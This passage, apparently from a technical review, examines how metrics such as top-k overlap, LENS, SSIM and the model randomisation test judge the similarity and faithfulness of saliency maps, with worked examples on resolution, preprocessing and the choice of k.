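chance level of LENS = 1 − (1 − k/n)^((2w + 1)²)

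Kamath and colleagues do not report this baseline. For their image sizes and values of k, it works out as follows:

| Setting | w = 0 | w = 1 | w = 2 | w = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 28 by 28, k = 100 | 0.13 | 0.71 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Flower photographs, 128 by 128, k = 1,000 | 0.06 | 0.43 | 0.79 | 0.95 |
| ImageNet, 227 by 227, k = 1,000 | 0.02 | 0.16 | 0.39 | 0.62 |

With integrated gradients on ImageNet, the 3-LENS recall of 0.71 is therefore not far above the chance level of 0.62. The chance correction introduced for top-k overlap reduces it to 0.25. The plain overlap of 0.26, corrected for its own chance level, is also 0.25, so by this measure the wider window could account for the entire rise from 0.26 to 0.71. Corrected recall is slightly higher than corrected overlap for simple gradients (0.44 versus 0.37) but lower for GradSHAP (0.09 versus 0.21).

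But LRP scores only 0.25, far below the supposed chance level. The formula must be wrong for its maps, most likely because their top pixels are clustered. The windows around neighbouring pixels overlap, so together they cover less area. With w = 3, a solid block of 32 by 32 top pixels covers only 38 by 38 pixels, or 2.8 per cent of an ImageNet photograph. An unrelated pixel would land there by chance 2.8 per cent of the time, not the 62 per cent the formula gives. The flower photograph's recall of 0.40 is also below the formula's 0.79, and its top pixels are visibly clustered.

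If the other methods' maps are also clustered, their LENS scores could be much better than the formula suggests. The published averages are not enough to settle this.

Randomly displaced maps make a better baseline. A researcher moves the whole altered map by a random distance in each direction, with pixels that leave the picture on one side re-entering on the other, and computes LENS again. This destroys the relation between the two maps but preserves nearly all the clustering. For recall, the average over all displacements is simply

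|N(S)| / n

or the share of the picture that the windows around the original top pixels cover. For precision, it is the share covered by the windows around the new ones. A researcher could therefore report the exact baseline just by counting pixels.

On the example map, the windows around the bar cover 15 of the 25 pixels, so the baseline for 1-LENS recall is 0.60. The near shift's perfect score is easy to get by chance, because a vertical three-pixel bar placed at random on the grid would also score 1 in nine of its 15 possible positions. As with plain overlap, maps of different photographs can provide a stricter baseline.

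Spreading out the top pixels removes most of the clustering and so raises the chance level again. With w = 3, the windows of 1,000 pixels have a combined area of 49,000 pixels, or 95 per cent of an ImageNet photograph, though they cover less than that because windows can still overlap. If the pixels are spread over the whole picture, their windows probably cover more than the 62 per cent expected for independently scattered pixels. The rise in LRP's score from 0.25 to 0.75 may reflect little more than the larger area. The same may be true of the flower photograph's 0.95, since 1,000 windows of 5 by 5 pixels have a combined area one and a half times that of the picture.

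This happens in the far shift. With k = 3 and w = 1, the algorithm selects the bar's 9 and 7, excludes the 8 between them, and has to take its third pixel from the background. That pixel is the 0.22 in column 4 of the original map and the 0.21 in column 1 of the far shift. Each happens to be next to a pixel of the other map's bar, so 1-LENS rises from 0 to 0.67, although the bar has moved across the picture.

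Results for a smaller network, SqueezeNet, suggest that the spread-out version also blurs the difference between noise and an attack. All of these figures are for integrated gradients on ImageNet:

| Change to the image | Top-k overlap | 3-LENS recall | 3-LENS precision | 3-LENS recall with spread-out pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random-sign perturbation | 0.31 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| Top-k attack | 0.05 | 0.28 | 0.32 | 0.73 |
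| Centre-of-mass attack | 0.09 | 0.40 | 0.21 | 0.72 |

Ordinary 3-LENS separates noise from the attacks well here, because noise leaves most important pixels close to where they were, while both attacks move most of them further away. The top-k attack looks stronger when measured by recall, and the centre-of-mass attack looks stronger when measured by precision. But with spread-out pixels, recall stays above 0.7 even under attacks designed to displace the map, so a high score in the last column is weak evidence that an explanation has stayed in place.

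### Use in recent work

Metrics that ignore position still seem common. Kiourti and colleagues repeat the criticism that overlap and rank correlation can penalise changes unfairly, but they compare maps by L2 distance, which also ignores position. *FRInGe* (2026) scales each map to an L2 length of 1 and reports the largest L2 change over ten noisy copies of the image, divided by the size of the noise. This test is based on max-sensitivity, which *Local Additive Feature Attribution* describes as a standard metric.

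*Bridging Human and Model Attention* (2026) compares explanation maps with records of where people looked. It uses Pearson correlation and two similarity measures for probability distributions, Jensen–Shannon and chi-square. None of the three accounts for spatial distance, which matters here because eye trackers are not perfectly accurate. *What do different evaluation metrics tell us about saliency models?* recommends including spatial distance so that a small error in the recorded position lowers the score only slightly. Blurring both maps first would also reduce the effect of such errors, but the score would then depend on the amount of blur.

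## Structural similarity, and tests in which a low score is the aim

Structural similarity (SSIM) comes from image processing, where engineers use it to judge how visibly a compressed photograph differs from the original. It compares two maps patch by patch. For a patch of map A and the patch in the same place in map B,

SSIM = (2μAμB + C₁) / (μA² + μB² + C₁) × (2σAB + C₂) / (σA² + σB² + C₂)

Here μA and μB are the mean scores of the two patches, σA² and σB² their variances, and σAB their covariance. The first factor is 1 if the means are equal. Without C₂, the second factor would be 1 for patches with the same pattern, 0 for unrelated patterns and −1 for exactly opposite ones. The constants prevent division by zero and are usually C₁ = (0.01L)² and C₂ = (0.03L)², where L is the range of possible scores. The SSIM of two whole maps is the average over all patches.

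### Patches that are almost flat

To compute SSIM on the example map, we divide every score by 9, so that the largest is 1, and use patches of 3 by 3 pixels. With L = 1, the constants are 0.0001 and 0.0009.

The patch in the bottom right corner contains only background. In the original and the reversed background, its means are 0.0125 and 0.0131, both variances are 0.000029 and the covariance is −0.000029. The first factor is 0.999. The second is

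(−0.000058 + 0.0009) / (0.000058 + 0.0009) = 0.88

The two patterns are exact opposites, so without C₂ this factor would be −1. But C₂ is 15 times the sum of the two variances, which pushes the result towards 1.

In a patch that contains the bar, the constants have little effect on SSIM. For rows 2 to 4 and columns 1 to 3, the original and the near shift have equal means, variances of 0.173 and a covariance of −0.086, so SSIM is −0.49. A negative covariance can make SSIM negative, although Mikriukov and colleagues, who use it to measure the stability of image explanations, give its range as 0 to 1.

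The effect of C₂ depends on how a researcher scales the maps. With the constants unchanged, the two corner patches score as follows:

| Scaling | SSIM of the corner patches |
|---|---|
| Raw scores | −0.68 |
| Divided by the largest score, 9 | 0.88 |
| Divided by 90, because one pixel elsewhere scores 90 in both maps | 0.999 |

A single extreme pixel can therefore make the rest of two maps look identical.

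Averaged over all nine patches, with the largest score in each map scaled to 1, the four altered versions score:

| Version | SSIM with the original |
|---|---|
| Reversed background | 0.95 |
| Near shift | −0.23 |
| Far shift | 0.00 |
| Rescaled | 1 |

Although SSIM was made for images, it also rates the near shift as worse than the far one. After a shift of one pixel, many patches contain both the bar's old and new positions, so high scores in one map coincide with low scores in the other. No patch contains both positions after the far shift.

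In a large map, most patches may contain no important pixel. Suppose the bar moves three columns in a 50 by 50 map, and the background scores are equally faint in both maps but unrelated. Only 30 of the 2,304 patches touch the bar in either map, and the average SSIM is about 0.88, although the two maps have nothing in common.

### The model randomisation test

Adebayo and colleagues tested explanation methods by randomising a network's weights layer by layer from the output end. They reasoned that a map can help someone debug a network only if it depends on what the network has learned, so a high SSIM between the maps from before and after randomisation counts against the method. They also randomised single layers while leaving the others intact. Their networks included Inception v3, trained on ImageNet and randomised in 17 steps, and smaller networks that classified handwritten digits and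 clothing.

They used four similarity metrics: Spearman's rho with and without absolute values, SSIM, and the correlation between histograms of oriented gradients (HOG). A HOG records the directions in which the heatmap's brightness changes within each cell of 16 by 16 pixels. It therefore describes the outlines in the heatmap and does not use the network's gradients.

Simple gradients and Grad-CAM passed because their maps changed. Guided backpropagation failed because its maps stayed almost the same however much of the network was random. This method computes gradients but discards negative values at each ReLU unit on the backward pass. On an X-ray from a dataset for estimating children's bone age, its maps for a trained network and one with completely random weights were virtually indistinguishable. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the Grad-CAM map by the guided backpropagation map, also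 failed.

In a companion test, Adebayo and colleagues trained networks on shuffled labels. The networks memorised more than 95 per cent of the training examples but did no better than chance on new ones. Their gradient maps differed substantially from those of a network trained on the correct labels, but guided backpropagation still marked most of a digit as evidence for its class.

The verdict on Grad-CAM depends on the metric. Its SSIM scores on Inception v3 stayed near the top of the range, about as high as those of guided backpropagation. This may be partly because enlarged Grad-CAM maps are smooth and often contain large areas of zeros, which leaves some patches almost flat.

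Adebayo and colleagues tested their metrics on unrelated maps by comparing gradient maps of 50 photographs with random noise. All four metrics averaged within 0.002 of zero. But noise varies strongly from pixel to pixel and has hardly any flat patches, so this test does not show how high two unrelated maps can score when both are mostly flat.

### Keeping the signs

The result for integrated gradients depended on the metric. The shape of a photographed bird remained recognisable in the maps after several steps of randomisation, and SSIM, HOG and the rho of absolute values all stayed high. But the rho of signed values fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised, and on Inception v3 its curve matched the one for simple gradients.

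This difference arises because integrated gradients with a black baseline gives every black pixel a score of exactly 0, whatever the weights are. Suppose 200 of the 784 pixels in a digit have nonzero scores, and randomising the weights gives those pixels new scores whose sizes and signs are unrelated to the old ones. If we rank the pixels by absolute value, the other 584 are tied at the bottom of both rankings, so rho is 0.97. If we keep the signs, the zeros move to the middle of each ranking, between the negative and positive scores, and rho averages 0.

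Sundararajan and Taly, two of the inventors of integrated gradients, made this objection in a 2018 note on earlier work by Adebayo and colleagues. According to *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022), Sundararajan and Taly showed that the method passes when the signs are kept. Adebayo and colleagues' own signed results agree. Both sides have a point, because the signed scores depend on the learned weights, but someone who sees only a heatmap of absolute values could mistake a random network's map for a real explanation.

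### Why noisy maps pass most easily

Binder and colleagues accept that an explanation should change when a model does, but they object to ranking methods by how much the maps change. They started from a contradiction between the randomisation test and another test, in which they replaced the 30 highest-scoring patches of an image one by one with blurred copies and recorded how far the network's score for the class fell. In this second test, run on three networks and 1,000 ImageNet photographs, guided backpropagation and several versions of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) clearly outperformed simple gradients, gradient × input and integrated gradients. In the randomisation test, the gradient methods did better than guided backpropagation and LRP.

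One explanation is noise. Binder and colleagues fix the mean scores of two patches and assume that their expected covariance is not negative. The covariance appears only in the numerator of SSIM's second factor, so for given variances the score is lowest when the covariance is zero. It is then at most

C₂ / (σA² + σB² + C₂)

which is close to zero if the variances are much larger than C₂. Independent random noise has zero covariance, so a meaningless map gets the best possible result. Their proof for Spearman's rho works the same way, because its numerator is the covariance of the ranks. Mean squared distance has the same weakness, except that noise makes it as large as possible. If the maps are scaled to a mean square of 1 and their means are near zero, it reaches 2, and simple gradients and integrated gradients did come close to 2 in their experiments.

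The assumption rules out reversed maps, which could score below zero. This seems reasonable, since there is no reason to expect random weights to reverse a map. But the argument is weak for flat patches. In the corners of the example map, the formula gives a limit of 0.94, so uncorrelated noise scores too high on SSIM if it is too faint.

A method that ignores the model completely could get a low score just by adding noise. Suppose it always draws the outline of the object and adds fresh noise to every map. If the noise makes up 90 per cent of each map's variance, it lowers the Pearson correlation between the maps of a trained and a random network from 1 to 0.1.

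Gradients in deep networks with ReLU units statistically resemble noise. A gradient map can still describe a network's local slopes correctly, even if those slopes vary erratically. A researcher cannot tell from the similarity score how much of the change in a map comes from this variation and how much from the loss of what the network had learned.

### What survives when the upper layers are random

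Binder and colleagues also argue that randomising a network's upper layers should not completely change a good map. If the lower layers do not respond to a pixel, the upper layers cannot respond to it either, whether they are trained or random. A faithful map should therefore give that pixel a score near zero in both cases, which makes the two maps more similar. They kept the first 12 layers of VGG-16 and randomised the rest five times. The LRP maps still marked features such as the outline of a fish, and the surface of a lake stayed unimportant.

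Some networks also have skip connections, which carry a signal past a layer unchanged. When Binder and colleagues randomised one layer of such a network, ResNet-34, the scores for its 1,000 classes still correlated strongly with the original ones. They then split the LRP map into the part that passes through the skip connection and the part that passes through the random weights. Only the second part, which was smaller, changed much.

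Even without skip connections, strong signals tend to remain strong. Binder and colleagues consider a single unit with random weights that receives a group of large inputs and a group of small ones, where every large input is at least K times every small one. If the large inputs make a positive total contribution, the probability that the small ones contribute at least as much is no more than

1/2 − arctan(K / √(S/L)) / π

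where S and L are the numbers of small and large inputs. For groups of equal size and K = 10, this is 3 per cent. If there are nine times as many small inputs, it is 9 per cent. The parts of a picture that strongly activate the lower layers will therefore probably still dominate the output. The theorem covers only one unit, and the evidence for whole networks comes from examples.

This argument is persuasive for the early steps of the test, when most of the network is intact. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that rho fell close to zero as soon as the last layer was randomised. The earlier layers were still intact, so it is hard to attribute so large a drop to lost knowledge alone. The paper suggests that randomisation may make the network's function less smooth and its gradients noisier.

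The argument is weaker for the last step, when no learned weights remain. Any structure left in the map can then come only from the input and the architecture. Adebayo and colleagues showed that even a single convolutional layer with a random filter makes several methods act like edge detectors. So if the bone-age map looks the same for a completely random network, it cannot show what the trained network learned about bones.

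The good results of guided backpropagation in the blurring test do not refute this. Blurring edges probably hurts almost any image classifier, so a map that highlights edges could do well without depending on the particular network. Binder and colleagues note that blurring patches produces partly implausible images and that the result depends on what replaces the patch. They still prefer such tests because they use the trained model rather than a randomised one that nobody would deploy.

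### Attempts to repair the methods and the test

One response, *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019), modified gradient × input and LRP so that their maps changed more under randomisation. With ordinary LRP, the structure of a bird was still visible after several blocks of VGG-16 had been randomised, and much less of it was visible with the modified version. If Binder and colleagues are right, this is not necessarily an improvement, because the intact lower layers were still responding to the bird.

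In *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024) changed the test instead. Their first version, Smooth MPRT (model parameter randomisation test), averages the maps from 50 slightly noisy copies of an image before making the comparison. It also starts randomising at the input end, so that lower layers cannot pass on learned features. Averaging raised SSIM most for gradient-based methods and barely affected guided backpropagation, as expected from Binder and colleagues' argument. But the largest gap in SSIM between two methods shrank only from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16 and from 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18. Either noise explains only a small part of the differences between methods, or averaging left much of the noise in place.

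Their second version, Efficient MPRT, does not measure similarity at all. It sorts the scores of a map into bins and computes the entropy

ξ = −Σpᵢ log pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of scores in bin i. The result of the test is the relative rise in entropy after all weights have become random:

(ξ after − ξ before) / ξ before

With ten equal bins from 0 to 9, the example map has 22 scores in the lowest bin and one in each of the top three, which gives an entropy of 0.50 (natural logarithms). If the scores were spread evenly over the ten bins, the entropy would be 2.30 and the test result 3.6.

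Using entropy avoids the problems of choosing a similarity metric, but entropy ignores position. If randomising the network moved the bar to the other side of the picture, as in the far shift, the result would be 0, even though the explanation had changed completely. The test therefore gives higher scores to maps that become more disordered, which is a different property from sensitivity to the model.

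Hedström and colleagues applied it to ten methods in four combinations of network and dataset. No method was consistently best, and the rankings differed greatly from those of the original test. Guided backpropagation, for example, moved ahead of simple gradients. They also included a method that returns random scores, which should come last. This method ranked lower than in the original test, but in some settings Grad-CAM, SmoothGrad or a version of LRP ranked below it.

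They then scored the reliability of the tests from 0 to 1. A reliable test's results should stay stable under minor disturbances and change under severe ones. Each new version beat the original in 12 of 16 comparisons, often by small margins. On ImageNet, the efficient version never scored more than 0.025 above the original. No test scored above 0.74 in any setting.

### What a low similarity score can establish

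Binder and colleagues conclude in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2023), the published version of their paper, that the similarity score should be used only as a yes-or-no test of whether randomisation affects a map. This is sensible, but it makes the test very easy to pass. Hedström and colleagues found that randomisation changed the maps from every method they tested to some degree, so they count every method as passing. If any change is enough, the test rejects little except procedures that ignore the model entirely, such as an edge detector.

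The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) presents the test as a necessary condition that even the simplest method should meet. A method can meet it without explaining anything. For example, a program could use a network's weights to seed a random number generator and return the numbers as a map. The same network would always get the same map, and changing a single weight would produce an unrelated one. The similarity after randomisation would be close to zero, but the values in the map would have nothing to do with the importance of the pixels.

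Low correlations after randomisation support only the claim that the maps depend on the weights, but researchers still draw stronger conclusions. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* measured low rank and Pearson correlations and took them as a sign that the highlighted regions are what the model sees.

A low score after randomisation would be more informative if the researcher also computed the similarity between maps from two neighbouring checkpoints of the same training run, which behave almost identically. If a method scores 0.1 after randomisation but 0.9 between the checkpoints, it responds much more to the loss of everything the network had learned than to a trivial change in the weights. If it scores 0.1 in both comparisons, as the random number generator would, the low score after randomisation is not evidence that the maps depend on what the network learned.

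## How resolution, preprocessing and the choice of k change the score

Before computing any metric, a researcher has to decide how many scores each map contains, how to process them and, for top-k overlap, how large k should be. These decisions can make the same two explanations look nearly identical or completely different, even when the metric stays the same.

### Map resolution

A fixed k covers a larger share of a smaller map. The usual k of 1,000 is 2 per cent of the pixels in a 224 by 224 map but 98 per cent of those in a 32 by 32 map. Any two sets of 1,000 pixels out of 1,024 share at least 976, so the overlap on the smaller map cannot fall below 0.976.

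The pixel count of an enlarged map also overstates its resolution, which is the number of separately scored units. For a 224 by 224 photograph, the last convolutional layer of ResNet50 has a 7 by 7 grid, so a Grad-CAM map has only 49 scores. If software enlarges the map in blocks to match the photograph, each cell becomes 1,024 identical pixels (32 by 32), so the top 1,000 pixels all lie in the highest-scoring cell. Top-1000 overlap between two such maps is 1 if the same cell scores highest in both (or at least 0.976 if the sorting routine breaks ties differently) and 0 otherwise. The order of the other 48 scores has no effect.

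Two unrelated maps of 49 cells have the same highest cell in one of every 49 comparisons on average, so the overlap expected by chance is 0.02, the same as for 50,176 independent pixels. But the standard deviation is 14 percentage points instead of 0.4, so a single comparison is almost worthless.

Most software enlarges maps smoothly, for example by bilinear interpolation, which blends scores between the centres of neighbouring cells. The table shows approximate top-1000 overlaps for three changes. Cells not mentioned score 0.

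| Change in the 7 by 7 map | Enlarged in blocks | Enlarged smoothly |
|---|---|---|
| Two neighbouring cells swap their scores of 0.90 and 0.89 | 0 | 0.99 |
| Two distant cells swap their scores of 0.90 and 0.89 | 0 | 0.98 |
| The only important cell moves one cell to the side | 0 | 0.05 |

Smooth enlargement divides the top 1,000 pixels between two almost equal cells, so a trivial swap in their order hardly changes the overlap. The overlap still reflects the third change, which is real, but the enlargement creates thousands of intermediate scores that the explanation method never computed.

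Enlarging a map in blocks does not affect Pearson correlation, cosine similarity, rho with average ranks or tau-b, because it repeats every score equally often. It does affect SSIM. About 90 per cent of the 3 by 3 patches then lie inside a single cell and are flat, so SSIM's second factor is 1 for those patches whatever the pattern of the cells. Comparing the 49 original scores is simpler and safer.

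### Compact and scattered maps

Maps with the same resolution can still differ in how their top pixels are arranged. Suppose a map moves one pixel to the right. A top pixel's position stays in the top set only if the pixel to its left was also a top pixel. Each unbroken horizontal run of top pixels therefore loses one position, and

overlap after the shift = 1 − (number of runs) / k

| Top pixels | k | Runs | Overlap after a one-pixel shift |
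|---|---|---|---|
| Solid square, 32 by 32 | 1,024 | 32 | 0.97 |
| Outline of the same square, one pixel wide | 124 | 62 | 0.50 |
| Scattered at random over 224 by 224 pixels | 1,024 | about 1,003 | 0.02 |
| Isolated, with no two side by side | 1,024 | 1,024 | 0 |

The solid square could move 16 pixels and still have an overlap of 0.5. Pixelwise metrics therefore make methods that produce smooth maps, such as Grad-CAM, look more robust than methods that produce grainy ones, such as simple gradients, even when the smooth maps have moved further.

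This is compatible with Kamath and colleagues' view that concentrated top pixels are more vulnerable, because that view concerns a different kind of change. A compact block withstands a small shift, but the whole block may drop out of the top set at once if another petal of the flower becomes slightly more important than the one containing the block.

A researcher can allow for compactness by also computing the overlap between each map and a copy of itself shifted by one pixel. Suppose noise in the image leaves a Grad-CAM map with an overlap of 0.90 and a gradient map with an overlap of 0.30, while a one-pixel shift leaves them with 0.97 and 0.05. The noise changed the Grad-CAM map more than the shift did and changed the gradient map less than the shift did, even though the raw overlaps suggest that the Grad-CAM map is more stable.

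### Signs, colours, extremes and blur

The next examples each compare an original map with two altered versions. In most of them, a preprocessing choice determines which version looks unchanged.

The first map explains a decision on a loan application:

| | Income | Past defaults | Savings | Age |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 6 | −5 | 2 | 1 |
| Version A | 6 | −1 | 2 | 1 |
| Version B | 6 | 5 | 2 | 1 |

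Ranking the features by signed score gives a top-2 overlap with the original of 1 for version A and 0.5 for version B. Ranking them by absolute value gives 0.5 for A and 1 for B. The absolute ranking does not show that past defaults count in the applicant's favour in B. The signed ranking does not show that they hardly matter in A, because their negative score had already kept them out of the original top two.

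Colour images require a similar choice about how to combine the channel scores for each pixel. Suppose one pixel has scores of 5, −5 and 0 for red, green and blue, and another has 1, 1 and 1. Adding the channels gives 0 and 3, so the second pixel ranks first. Keeping the largest absolute value gives 5 and 1, so the first pixel ranks first. If the first pixel's green score rises from −5 to −1, its sum becomes 4 and it moves to the top by sum, while the ranking by largest absolute value stays the same. If its scores instead shrink to 0.5, −0.5 and 0, the top pixel changes by largest absolute value but not by sum. Taking absolute values before adding the channels, rather than after, gives the original first pixel a score of 10 instead of 0.

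Clipping replaces every score above some limit with the limit, usually so that a few extreme pixels do not make the rest of a heatmap look blank. In the earlier case where one pixel scored 100 in both the example map and the near shift, clipping both maps at 9 lowers the Pearson correlation from 0.98 to 0.16. But clipping can also hide a change. If the bar faded from 9, 8 and 7 to 1, 1 and 1, clipping both maps at 1 would make them identical. Clipping also creates ties. At the 99th percentile, it leaves about 500 pixels of a 224 by 224 map sharing the highest score, so top-100 overlap depends on how the sorting routine orders them.

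Blurring favours groups of high scores over single ones. In this row of eight pixels, blurring replaces each score with the average of the pixel and its neighbours, counting positions beyond the edge as 0:

| | Scores | Highest pixel | Highest pixel after blurring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0, 9, 0, 0, 4, 4, 4, 0 | 2nd | 6th |
| Version A | 0, 0, 0, 0, 4, 4, 4, 0 | One of the 4s | 6th |
| Version B | 0, 9, 0, 0, 0, 4, 0, 0 | 2nd | 1st, 2nd or 3rd |

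Only version B has the same highest pixel as the original without blurring, and only version A does with blurring. Blurring gives the better answer if the isolated 9 is noise, but if the 9 is a small lesion, blurring removes the most important finding before the maps are compared.

### Words and regions instead of pieces and pixels

Language models split uncommon words into pieces, each with its own attribution score. Suppose the three pieces of "unconvincing" score 2 each, and "dull", a single piece, scores 5. Adding the pieces ranks "unconvincing" first with 6, while averaging them ranks "dull" first. If one piece of "unconvincing" falls to 0.5, the top word changes only when scores are added. If "dull" falls to 1.5 instead, the top word changes only when they are averaged. Adding favours words with many pieces, while averaging penalises those whose importance lies in one piece.

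The equivalent for images is to score regions. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025) uses region rankings to find out whether a classifier relies on a shortcut, a cue that happens to accompany the correct label in the training data. In one experiment, 4,975 of the 5,000 blond people in the training photographs were women, so a model could learn to recognise blond hair partly by gender. The researchers compared this model with one trained to predict gender and with a baseline trained on more balanced data.

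They divided each Grad-CAM map into regions, averaged the scores in each region and ranked the regions. The median rank of each region over 1,000 test images gave one ranking per model. They then computed a partial correlation, which measures how closely the rankings of the hair and gender models agree once the part that the baseline's ranking can account for has been removed. The same procedure applied to chest X-rays, where the label was fluid around the lungs and the possible shortcut was sex. The results barely depended on how they divided the image:

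| Images and network | Grid, 8 × 8 | Grid, 16 × 16 | 64 superpixels | 256 superpixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces, ResNet50 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Faces, InceptionV3 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| Chest X-rays, ResNet50 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| Chest X-rays, InceptionV3 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.79 |

Superpixels are regions whose borders follow edges in the images. The agreement between the columns is weaker evidence than it looks. The ResNet50 maps have only 49 original scores and each partition has at least 64 regions, so all four partitions mostly resample the same coarse grid. A method that scores individual pixels would provide a stricter test.

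Achara and colleagues prefer blocks to pixels because averaging removes noise and ranking removes differences in scale. As evidence, they report that their correlations were stable when they retrained the models from different random starting points. But taking the median over 1,000 images also removes noise, so this stability does not show how much the blocks contributed.

They also found it more informative to rank the regions within each image and then combine the ranks than to combine the scores first. The two methods can give different rankings. If region A scores 10, 1 and 1 in three images and region B scores 2 in all of them, A has the higher average score, but B ranks first in two of the three images and has the better median rank.

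Dividing a map into regions can make a small shift look worse than a large one if the small shift crosses a border. If we divide the 5 by 5 example map into columns 1 to 2 and columns 3 to 5, moving the bar from column 2 to column 3 changes the top region, but moving a bar from column 3 to column 5 does not. Repeating the comparison with different borders would expose this. Achara and colleagues recommend reporting a coarse and a fine partition, along with an anatomical one where an atlas exists. When regions differ widely in size, they suggest adjusting for area or using a high percentile of the scores, so that large regions do not dominate.

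### The choice of k

On the example map, changing k is enough to reverse the order of the altered versions:

| k | Reversed background | Near shift | Far shift | Chance level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.12 |
| 5 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| 20 | 0.75 | 1 | 1 | 0.80 |
| 25 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

At k = 6, all three versions score 0.5. At smaller k, the version with the reversed background scores as most similar to the original, while at k just above 6, the shifted versions do. A researcher who reported only k = 10 would conclude that moving the bar across the picture changes the map less than rearranging the faint noise.

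Kamath and colleagues plotted overlap and 1-LENS precision (the version of overlap that counts neighbouring pixels as matches) for integrated gradients under random perturbations and the top-k attack. They used values of k up to 100 on three datasets of small images and up to 1,000 on flower photographs. In every setting, a large gap remained between the two measures even at high k, so their criticism of plain overlap does not depend on one particular k.

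But part of that gap is due to chance, and the chance level rises with k. For independently scattered pixels on MNIST, it rises from 0.03 at k = 20 to 0.13 at k = 100 for overlap, and from 0.21 to 0.71 for 1-LENS. A curve may therefore rise only because the sets are larger. On the flower photographs, both curves for the attack on an ordinarily trained network lie roughly between 0.05 and 0.35, so the change is large even by the more lenient metric. For a network trained to resist adversarial images, they lie roughly between 0.4 and 0.8, so the advantage of this training on these photographs seems to hold for any k in the plotted range.

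The k used by an attack can differ from the k used to compare the maps. On MNIST, the attack lowered the scores of the top 200 pixels, but the main comparison used k = 100. On the other datasets the two values were the same, so this mismatch could partly explain differences between datasets.

### Setting k as a fraction, or separately for each map

Setting k to a fixed percentage of the features makes the chance level the same for every input. With k = 5, the chance level is 0.5 for a ten-word sentence and 0.05 for a 100-word review, but with k at 10 per cent it is 0.1 for both.

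A fixed percentage still cannot match the number of features that matter, which varies between tasks. Mercier, Bhatt and colleagues (2022), in *Time to Focus*, measured this for a convolutional network that classifies time series, such as heartbeats or engine noise. They began with a series of zeros and restored the original data points in order of importance until the network gave the original prediction for 90 per cent of 100 test samples. When integrated gradients supplied the order, the share of points needed was:

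| Dataset | Points needed |
|---|---|
| Anomaly (single unusual points) | 1% |
| ECG5000 (heartbeats) | 11% |
| CharacterTrajectories (pen movements) | 12% |
| UWaveGestureLibraryAll (hand gestures) | 12% |
| FaceDetection (brain recordings) | 63% |
| FordA (engine noise) | 70% |

A k of 10 per cent would be about right for heartbeats but would include only a seventh of the points needed for engine noise. The share of points needed also depends on the explanation method. For FaceDetection, guided backpropagation needed only 2 per cent. These figures are rough guides to k, since a series filled with zeros is unlike anything in the training data. The 1 per cent for Anomaly is especially doubtful because all 12 methods reached it. Perhaps the network already gives the most common label to an empty series.

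A researcher can instead choose k separately for each map, for example as the smallest number of features that make up 80 per cent of its total. This gives k = 3 for the example map and k = 15 if the bar fades to 0.25, 0.24 and 0.23. The increase in k shows a change that top-3 overlap does not detect. But the two top sets now differ in size, so the overlap formula does not apply. The Jaccard index still applies and equals 3/15, or 0.2. Using the original map's k for both maps restores the overlap of 1 but hides the fading again.

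### How much a threshold matters in practice

In *Unpacking the Evaluators*, Karagoz, Ozcelebi and Meratnia (2026) measured how the threshold affects the score, although they compared explanation maps with masks of the correct area rather than with each other. They used Grad-CAM, Guided Grad-CAM, integrated gradients and simple gradients on four datasets: artificial images of shapes, a three-dimensional version of these, MRI slices of brain tumours and CT scans of lungs. They drew each mask in four forms, as a filled region, an outline, a bounding box or a single point. They kept the top 1, 5, 10, 15, 20, 30, 50, 75, 90 and 100 per cent of each map and scored the match at every threshold.

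One of their metrics, intersection over union, is the Jaccard index between the retained pixels and the mask. They considered a curve level from the point where it stayed within 5 per cent of its total range of its final value. For outlines, intersection over union levelled off at these thresholds:

| Dataset | Grad-CAM | Guided Grad-CAM | Integrated gradients | Simple gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
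| Shapes, 2D | 90% | 75% | 30% | 90% |
| Shapes, 3D | 75% | 50% | 20% | Never |
| Brain MRI | 90% | 75% | 90% | 90% |
| Lung CT | 75% | 90% | Never | Never |

The score thus kept changing over most of the range in nearly every case, including at all the thresholds that researchers normally use. The point where it levels off is not a good threshold. At 100 per cent the retained set is the whole image, so intersection over union equals the share of the image that the mask covers, whatever the explanation. A score close to that value is therefore little evidence about the map. Similarly, top-k overlap is always 1 when k includes every feature. The score for integrated gradients on the 3D shapes may have levelled off early simply because many values in empty space were tied at zero.

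Karagoz and colleagues also measured sensitivity by the interquartile range of each curve, which is the spread of the middle half of its values. They found that Hausdorff distance was the most sensitive metric. It is the largest distance from any pixel in one set to the nearest pixel in the other, so one stray pixel can determine it. The comparison may exaggerate how much more sensitive it is, because Hausdorff distance has no upper limit while the other metrics run from 0 to 1.

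Single-point masks gave more stable scores than regions or outlines, but this stability is not always useful. In the 2D images, the point was a disk of 13 pixels. The top 1 per cent of a 224 by 224 map contains about 502 pixels, so intersection over union cannot exceed 13/502, or 0.026, which leaves the score little room to vary. Keeping a larger percentage of pixels lowers this limit further.

The pointing game checks only whether the map's highest pixel lies inside the mask. Its formula contains no threshold, and its curve was flat from the start on both sets of shapes. But on the MRI slices the curve mostly levelled off at 15 to 30 per cent, presumably because the software applied the threshold before looking for the highest pixel.

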